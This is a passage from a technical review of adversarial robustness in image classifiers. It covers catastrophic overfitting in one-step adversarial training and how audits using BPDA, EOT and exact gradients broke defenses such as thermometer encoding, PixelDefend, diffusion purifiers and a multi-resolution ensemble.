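A lack of variety in the perturbations can't be what makes FGSM training fail. Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by adding variety, because plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε and the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel of the result to the edge of its range. Training on these perturbations gave 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

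Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For a random start and a step of size α, the average squared change per pixel, ignoring the limits of the brightness range, is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

With ε at 8 levels, a step of 10 gives a typical change of about 7.1 levels, because some pixels start too far from the edge to reach it. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the gradient step is less likely to overshoot into a region where the slope has changed. A step of 16 always reaches the edge, which brings the typical change back to 8 levels. Wong and colleagues saw robustness fall to zero in this setting.

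If the length of the perturbation is what matters, a random start should be unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7 levels and early stopping, and got 45.4% robust accuracy. The random-start method got 45.6%, and plain FGSM with the full 8-level step got 36.4%.

Shortening the step only raises the budget at which training collapses. Plain FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 up to a budget of 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets, so Wang and Zhang's good result with two steps at 8/255 doesn't hold at every budget.

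To see what changes during a collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its allowed set. If the loss is linear over the whole set, the alignment is 1 and FGSM is exact. In the one-pixel example, the slope at 15 of 16 random points has the opposite sign from the slope at the original value.

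In a run at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. The one-step inner search therefore works well at first, partly because randomly initialized networks have well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove this alignment for a simple one-layer case.

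The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to individual filters.

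Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓ ℓ(x), ∇ₓ ℓ(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. This penalizes the dent directly instead of trying to step around it. With GradAlign, one-step training on CIFAR-10 survived at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which uses up much of the time saved by taking one step.

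The failure has since occurred even with this penalty. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three GradAlign runs at 16/255 ended with 0% accuracy under PGD and 69.5% under FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported stable training at that budget, so the method may depend on settings that differed between the two papers.

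A one-step method that works on one dataset can also fail on another. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used two later one-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 to train models on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to about 1.9% with both methods.

### Pan's measurements of a collapse

Most studies check robustness once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the network every 100 batches, or more often in some runs, to follow the collapse in finer detail. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive checks.

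Most of the change happened between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Someone tracking only accuracy on unmodified images and under the training attack would have concluded that training was going well.

A PGD test with few steps would have been just as misleading. Robust accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. In runs with finer measurements, the cosine gave a brief warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped.

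The images became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the previously robust images failed 100 or more batches before the median image. The early failures tended to be images that the network had classified by a narrow margin before the collapse. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights. After each update, the average w̄ became 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w, where w is the current weights, so it reflected roughly the last 2,000 updates. The averaged network, with its batch-normalization statistics recomputed, kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse.

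This gave Pan a robust network and a broken one that were close together, so it was possible to examine what lay between them. Pan took 12 pairs of averaged and current weights from around the collapse, and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

At each point along the line, Pan recomputed the training attack, the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy. For the six pairs from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, and the steepest drop began 60–80% of the way across. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the broken end. The measured risk L̂ hardly changed because the true risk L and the obscurity rose together.

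Pan concludes that the training loss does not correct the weights when they drift out of the robust region. Gradient descent corrects movement in a direction only if the loss changes in that direction, and the loss is nearly flat in the direction of this drift. On Pan's account, noise from random batches can therefore move the weights out of the region.

The flatness is real but probably less extreme than it sounds. Pan's training recipe softens the labels so much that even a perfect classifier would have a loss of about 1.5, while random guessing gives 2.3. If the interpolation used the same loss, 7.5% of a typical value such as 1.9 would be about 0.14, nearly a fifth of the 0.8 gap between perfect classification and random guessing.

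Aimless drift also fits plain FGSM training poorly. Pan reports that the drift there has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. This suggests that something in the training is pushing the weights toward the masked region. A likely candidate is the reward that Tramèr and colleagues identified, since accuracy under the training attack roughly doubled in the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded. The interpolation shows that this reward had not yet appeared in the loss around the time of the collapse, but it doesn't rule out that the reward appeared later.

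### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's fix is to return to the averaged weights, since they stay robust for longer. After each epoch, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch.

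The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, which reached 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with it, about the same as with averaged weights alone. Pan therefore applied the reset to a different one-step method, which adds penalties that keep the network's outputs on modified and unmodified images close. Without the reset, two of four runs of this method collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With it, none of the four collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.10% for the strongest earlier one-step method and 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights.

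The four surviving runs are limited evidence that the safeguard works, because Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The program performed resets in only one of the four, so the other run that had collapsed without the safeguard survived this time without a reset. Small changes to the code alter the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse.

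The controls on the run that did need resets are more convincing. With a threshold of 8 points, it finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the first reset came one epoch later, by which time the averaged weights were already contaminated, and the run finished at 7.9%. A single reset at epoch 18, with no detector, gave 50.0%. Strengthening the penalties instead of resetting when the alarm went off gave 7.1%, and separately, a strong continuous pull toward the average gave 8.2%. Returning to the averaged weights at the right time seems to have saved this run.

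The safeguard also depends on a reliable held-out PGD test, and in one collapsed run the test was not reliable. Accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59%, while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute the collapse to the shape of the gradient, the size of the step, or a pattern hidden in the perturbations. Each proposes a fix based on its explanation that prevents at least some collapses. The success of these fixes is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because many different constraints on a network would make its loss smoother. The observations on which the papers disagree are more informative.

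Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. They measure concentration with the participation ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which ranges from 1, when a single pixel value carries the whole gradient, to the total number of pixel values, when all contribute equally. For a gradient of (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the ratio is about 1.06 out of a possible 4. FGSM changes all four pixels by the same amount, so three of those changes have almost no effect on the linearized loss, and the perturbation points well away from the gradient (cosine 0.51).

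Their main observation is that training collapsed when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel, but not when it limited the perturbation's overall length (the ℓ₂ norm). However, the two budgets allowed perturbations of very different lengths. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 has an ℓ₂ norm of about 443/255, while the ℓ₂ budget was 32/255. Training therefore collapsed when perturbations were about 14 times as long, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation would predict without invoking concentration.

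The same confusion affects Mehouachi and Jabari's results for intermediate norms with exponent p. Values of 32 and above delayed the collapse without preventing it, while lower values prevented it but gave less robustness. Their fix lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, but lowering p at a fixed budget also shortens the longest allowed perturbation. Comparing perturbations of equal length but different concentration would separate the effects of length and concentration.

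Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network becoming tuned to one step size. They varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high at some sizes and fell sharply at others, even along the direction used in training. This is direct evidence that the loss rises and falls between the image and the training perturbation, which explains how a network can do better on FGSM inputs than on unmodified images.

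The SORA method chooses the step size by estimating how the loss curves along the step. It compares the slope in the step's direction at the start and the end. If the slope at the end of a step of size α is r times the starting slope, with r < 1, a quadratic approximation puts the peak of the loss at α/(1 − r). For example, with a step of 8 levels and r = −0.6, the slope has changed sign and the peak is at 5 levels. SORA uses a smoothed version of this rule, with figures from earlier batches, and then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the chosen size. It reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST.

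An experiment on PathMNIST by Teymourian and colleagues suggests that variation across pixels matters little, although they attribute much of the benefit to variation in the perturbations. Removing the random draw changed PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size cut it to 17.2%. This agrees with the edge-only PGD experiment, in which perturbations without intermediate values worked just as well. In both cases, reaching a high loss mattered more than varying the steps.

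Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker hides in training data so that a network responds to it instead of the image. In their account, called trigger overfitting, FGSM perturbations for each class share a faint pattern, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern. They tested this by adding a loss term that discourages perturbations from resembling their class average. With a random start and a budget of 16/255, final PGD-10 accuracy rose from 0% to 34.0%.

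Tramèr and colleagues showed earlier that a network can do something like this. They replaced digit images completely with their signed gradients, and their FGSM-trained network still classified 43% correctly. Researchers had already noticed that FGSM can leak the label into the perturbation, and Kurakin and colleagues recommended stepping toward the least likely class to avoid this. The ImageNet network in the first table was trained on that version and still masked its gradients, so masking doesn't require an obvious leak of the correct label.

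The perturbations that Zhao and colleagues measured don't fit the account neatly either. Perturbations for different classes were clearly separate before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterward. If the network were mainly inferring labels from the perturbations, one might have expected the classes to become easier to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that a second pathway in the network has come to dominate the gradients.

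The accounts also lead to different predictions about which weights are damaged. Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and suggested that these weights form the pathway that responds to the trigger. Penalizing them kept all three runs stable at 16/255. The runaway filter in the four-filter network looks similar.

In Pan's run at 8/255, however, large weights don't account for most of the lost robustness. Resetting the most-changed weights to their pre-collapse values raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The damage was spread widely through the network. Large weights may still help a collapse to start, or matter more at large budgets.

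The strongest support for the explanations based on curvature is that, in two papers, gradients became unreliable before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several indicators batch by batch, and the two that compare gradients at nearby points began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM diverged from accuracy under PGD. Pan found that the directions of the training attack and PGD diverged 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Zhao and colleagues compared epoch 5 with epoch 20, an interval too long to show whether the class patterns appear before the gradients become unreliable or only once the network is masking them.

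## Defenses whose design breaks the gradient

In catastrophic overfitting, training produces weights that make the gradient search for adversarial examples fail. Other defenses cause this failure by design, because they pass the image through a step with no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues sorted the resulting obfuscated gradients by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, and vanishing or exploding gradients come from computations so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. For each kind, they gave attackers a way to recover a usable direction.

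### Shattered gradients

Rounding is the simplest cause of a shattered gradient, since the output stays constant as the input changes and then jumps. Numerical instability can do the same damage. Many defenses with this problem have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f is an ordinary classifier. The cleaning should leave a normal image almost as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g should be close to that of the identity function, which is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) relies on this:

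∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the real defense forward but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step had done nothing.

A defense for the two-pixel classifier with the score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 might round each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. At (0.6, 0.5), a tiny change doesn't alter the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so its step has the usual signs, (−1, +1). With steps of 0.04, the first step leads to (0.56, 0.54), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.5) and scores 0.4. The second leads to (0.52, 0.58), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6) and scores −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong.

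In its general form, BPDA lets the attacker replace any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a similar differentiable function, but only on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the replacement on the forward pass. The attack then failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another, presumably because it was optimizing against a different classifier.

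### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses transform the image at random before classifying it, or switch off random parts of the network. A gradient from one run describes a version of the classifier that the next run won't use. Expectation over transformation (EOT) has the attacker aim at the average over all versions instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

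where t is a random transformation, so the attacker can draw a number of transformations at each step and average their gradients.

The number of draws needed depends on the noise. Suppose the average slope for some pixel is 0.1, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time.

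One defense resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border. Its designers attacked 21 fixed resizing patterns at once, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and they dismissed an attack on more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the 21 patterns. They used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Uesato and colleagues drew new random patterns during their attack and cut accuracy from 36% to about 1% at a budget of 2 brightness levels.

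### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense may run its own optimization loop on every input. Differentiating through the loop multiplies together one derivative from each step. If each derivative is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each is 1.1, they increase it by a factor of about 14,000.

Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable function h whose outputs the defense leaves alone:

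g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The loop then has no effect on any image the attacker considers, so the attacker can search over z with the gradient of f(h(z)).

Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits, shows both the strength of this idea and its limit. It has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. Given an input, it runs gradient descent to find the generated image closest to it and classifies that image instead. The natural choice for h is G itself, so Athalye and colleagues minimized

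‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ′(G(z))

where ℓ′ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between staying close and causing an error. This found adversarial examples for every image among the generator's own outputs. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged and misclassify them. The actual defense finds the closest generated image only approximately, so it changes the images slightly, and they no longer fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which fooled the actual defense on 45% of images. Its success on the other 55% is hard to attribute to the idea behind Defense-GAN, since it comes from the imprecision of the defense's search.

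### The 2018 case study

In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients and broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, only partially. The table lists the defenses with a clear claimed figure, each under its own threat model.

| Defense | Data | Kind of obfuscation | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
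| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, strongest version | MNIST | Vanishing | Over 95% | 55% |

Different input transformations required different attack methods. BPDA with the identity function worked against JPEG compression and against reducing the number of brightness levels, while EOT worked against random cropping. Two other transformations rebuilt the image from randomly chosen parts and had no derivative, so the attack combined both methods. Uesato and colleagues also defeated JPEG compression with their SPSA attack, which used no gradient and reduced accuracy from 15% to 0%.

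Stochastic activation pruning, which drops neurons at random, also fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode.

The remaining case was a detector that its designers had proposed as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. It measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbors in the network's internal representation. It has a gradient, but that gradient describes the distance to the current neighbors, which change as the attack modifies the image. An attack that included the detector in its objective therefore never succeeded. An attack that ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident in a wrong answer did succeed. The detector passed 97% of those images as normal, compared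 with 98% of unmodified images.

The two defenses that held up were PGD training and a related method. The related method was originally reported to have only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 4/255, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding deserves a closer look because it combined an obfuscated gradient with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to break that linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, the entries are

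τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

so with ten levels a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, much as the liquid in a thermometer rises past successive marks.

Ordinary gradient steps are not meaningful on this kind of code, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for it, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). The attack assigns adjustable weights to the levels that a pixel may take within the budget, follows the gradient with respect to those weights, and then chooses one level for each pixel. They used seven steps of LS-PGA as the inner search in adversarial training and reported that accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

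For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard step with a ramp on the backward pass:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For the pixel of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up restores the exact code, but the first six ramp entries have a slope of 1, unlike the code's entries. The attacker can add up the network's gradients for those six entries to estimate which way to move the pixel.

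On a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, LS-PGA had left 50% accuracy at 8/255. BPDA left 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. On the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. A PGD-trained network without the encoding keeps about 50% in their comparison.

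The original evaluation already gave reason to doubt the LS-PGA result. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network had cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, so its white-box accuracy could not have been higher than that, regardless of the accuracy measured under LS-PGA.

The encoded network ended up worse than one trained in the ordinary way because, according to Athalye and colleagues, it had trained against a comparatively weak attack and so never adapted to a stronger one. Even without adversarial training, when the network had no chance to adapt to LS-PGA, the attack missed adversarial examples for half the images. When such a search supplies the training inputs, many weight updates lower the loss at images that were already harmless, and the images that BPDA would find never enter the training data. At least 50 of the 80 points of measured accuracy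 came from LS-PGA's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

PGD on an ordinary network doesn't have this problem, so more of its updates land near the true worst case. Combining the design with adversarial training is therefore worse than either part suggests. Rounding added after robust training hides adversarial examples from the evaluator, and rounding added before training also hides them from the training algorithm. The comparison doesn't isolate the weak attack as the cause, since the encoding may also make robust classification harder to learn. Training an encoded network on adversarial examples generated with BPDA would separate the two effects.

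### PixelDefend in two audits

PixelDefend assumes that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every image, and adjusts the input within a fixed distance to raise its probability. The classifier then labels the adjusted image. The paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It ruled out an attack on the complete system because gradients would vanish when backpropagated through the adjustment procedure and would take too much computation.

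Athalye and colleagues skipped the purification procedure on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system with SPSA. Their version of the defense used gradient descent in place of the original pixel-by-pixel search and let the purifier move each pixel by up to 16 levels. It kept 75% accuracy under one FGSM step computed on the undefended classifier, but only about 10% under SPSA. The two teams' starting figures differ because they tested under different conditions. Their similar final figures are good evidence that the defense is weak, because one attack approximates the missing derivative and the other doesn't use it.

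Even the remaining 10% may overstate PixelDefend's robustness. SPSA has to purify many slightly different images to estimate one gradient direction, and Uesato and colleagues warn that requiring this much computation is itself a form of obscurity, since a longer run could find more adversarial examples. PixelDefend also added no robustness when Athalye and colleagues placed it in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

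The defense's assumption that adversarial images have low probability is also doubtful. Uesato and colleagues used PixelCNN as a detector, with a probability threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. When they instead searched for images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none. These adversarial examples had a higher probability under PixelCNN than the photographs they came from.

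### Diffusion purification

Better generative models revived the same idea. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, from 2022, first mixes the input with random noise,

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then runs the denoiser repeatedly to recover a clean image for the classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the denoiser should restore only what belongs in a natural image.

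An attacker facing a diffusion purifier must deal with both randomness and a very long computation. The identity version of BPDA is also poorly suited to these purifiers, because they make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) illustrates, while JPEG compression and blurring filters leave such images nearly unchanged. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers with few diffusion steps are more vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute, while those with many steps lose accuracy on unmodified images. Some of the benefit of using a moderate number of steps could therefore come from gradient masking.

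Exact gradients are possible, but storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Attackers therefore store only the partly denoised images and recompute the rest when needed. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, a rounding discrepancy made the denoiser run at slightly different diffusion times on the forward and backward passes. Others averaged over too few noise samples or left out part of the path by which the input affects the output.

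The usual test had a separate flaw, which was that it purified the final adversarial image only once before recording whether the classifier got it right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image again, and a later purification may lead to an error. Suppose each purification independently has a 20% chance of leading to an error. A single trial counts the image as robust 80% of the time, but the classifier is right in all of ten trials only 11% of the time. If the defender instead takes a majority vote over ten purifications, the answer is right about 97% of the time.

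Kassis and colleagues report both measures for ten purifications on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table also includes GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising.

| Purifier | Gradient used by the attack | Correct in all ten purifications | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
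| GDMP | Exact | 7.0% | 16.8% |

DiffPure with a majority vote kept nearly 40% accuracy under attack. The standard error is about 3 points with 256 test images, and a better attack could lower the accuracy further. This is a little less than the 44.0% that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack, though DiffPure is more accurate on unmodified images, at 91%.

Kassis and colleagues then reduced majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.1% or less with an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels, which the purifier's noise doesn't remove. The attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, but it can change single pixels by more than 8/255. The result therefore shows that the purifiers are easy to fool with changes that people would overlook, but not that the 39.5% at the original budget was too high.

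Correcting the gradients also seems to have settled whether diffusion purifiers require a specialized attack instead of plain EOT. Wang and colleagues argued that EOT fails on these defenses because it averages gradients that point in different directions, and they proposed concentrating on the most vulnerable purifications. After Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients in both attacks, the specialized one reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 38.3%, compared with 39.5% for plain EOT, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, the specialized attack was clearly weaker, leaving accuracy at 25.4% compared with 16.8% for plain EOT.

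The largest collapse came from a missing second derivative. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, by nudging the partly denoised image u toward the input x. With a simple squared distance, each nudge has the form

u′ = u − η · ∇ᵤ ½(u − x)² = u − η(u − x)

which depends on x with a slope of η. The nudge is itself a gradient, though, and standard software treats an inner gradient as a constant unless told otherwise. It then reports a slope of zero, and the attacker concludes that changing the input has no effect. MimicDiffusion had reported about 92% accuracy under adaptive attack. With the missing term restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 26–28% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and under 5% when all 128 had to be right. *TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier built around an optimization loop, now makes this second-order term a requirement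 for a proper evaluation.

Evaluation practice is still uneven. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed both a stricter way to test these defenses and an improved purifier, but it tested the new purifier only with the attack that had defeated the old one, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real*. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 66.23% average accuracy for a new purifier, with BPDA as its main tool for white-box attacks. That figure could hold up, but DiffPure's measured accuracy was 33 points higher under BPDA than under exact gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a tool for computing exact gradients through such purifiers, so limited memory is becoming a weaker reason not to use them.

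Even attacks that use exact gradients through these purifiers may miss adversarial examples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) ran such attacks on purifiers for the web pages that AI agents view as images. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. At a perturbation budget of 128/255, half the full brightness range, the two still kept 30% and 35% accuracy on a sample of ten pages. An attacker with that much freedom should almost always succeed, so the attack was probably still too weak.

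### Compression as a purifier

Image compression discards detail that people don't notice, which may include an attacker's changes. Räber and colleagues tested several learned compression models by compressing and restoring ImageNet photographs before passing them to a standard classifier. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, appeared to block the attack almost completely. The system correctly classified 78.7% of unmodified images and 78.8% under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 with full access to the gradients.

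An attack that has no effect at all is suspicious, and further tests explain why this one failed. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, PGD did about as well as before, so the gradient had carried almost no information. PGD on the classifier alone, with no knowledge of the compression, cut accuracy to 48.8%, and BPDA with the identity function cut it to 10.9%. For the strongest attack, they trained a second network to imitate the compression model and used its gradients on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.98%.

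The result was different for CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it fills in plausible texture where the original detail has been lost. At 4/255, attacks using the true gradients were stronger than attacks using BPDA, as one would expect without severe masking. Using more attack steps still made a large difference (see the table).

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
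|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

About 19% accuracy remained at high realism, roughly half of what a ten-step test would give. The last doubling of the steps changed little, so running this attack for longer probably won't remove the remaining accuracy. At 8/255, accuracy was 6.5% after 400 steps.

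Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives genuine robustness, and that masking doesn't explain the advantage of high realism over low. The first claim seems right for small budgets, at least against current attacks, but the second is less certain. The loss surface with CRDR in place was about six times as variable as the classifier's own at both settings, and at 16/255, attacks using the imitation network's gradients sometimes worked better than attacks using the true ones. The low-realism version also starts from a lower accuracy, which accounts for some of the gap. Placing CRDR in front of 11 leading robust classifiers made all of them less accurate, so the robustness that remains has limited value as a practical defense.

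### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that doesn't purify the image. They gave the classifier several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and color changes. They also used predictions from many layers of the network, because they had noticed that earlier layers often still give the right answer when an attack fools the final layer. They reported that, without adversarial training, the defense reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

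A rule called CrossMax combines the class scores from the layers. It rescales the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers. To raise the final score of a wrong class, an attacker has to raise its score in several layers, and the layer that holds third place keeps changing as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as a strength, but it also means that the gradient at any moment reflects only a few of the layers and soon becomes inaccurate.

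*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* retrained the defense from its released code and attacked it in stages. Each middle row of the table adds a technique to the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
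| Gradients averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more samples and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax from the copy used to compute the attack. The attackers computed adversarial examples on this copy, which averaged the layers instead, then applied them to the real defense. Replacing a component on the forward pass as well as the backward pass had worked poorly against some of the 2018 defenses, but this copy was evidently similar enough for its adversarial examples to work on the real defense.

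Under the audit's attack, the defense kept around 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, with an uncertainty of 1 to 2 points over repeated runs on 100 images. That is more than an undefended network would keep, but far less than claimed. The defense had seemed credible partly because attacks on it produced recognizable changes, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model with this property will be robust. The audit provides a counterexample, because the defense's gradients were easy to interpret but of little use for finding nearby adversarial examples.

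The audit's first version had reported accuracy near zero, which was also wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three, and potentially 160/255 after twenty. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger configuration using all 54 layers, under attacks that stayed within the 8/255 limit. That figure comes from the defense's designer and nobody else has confirmed it in print, but the audit didn't test that configuration.

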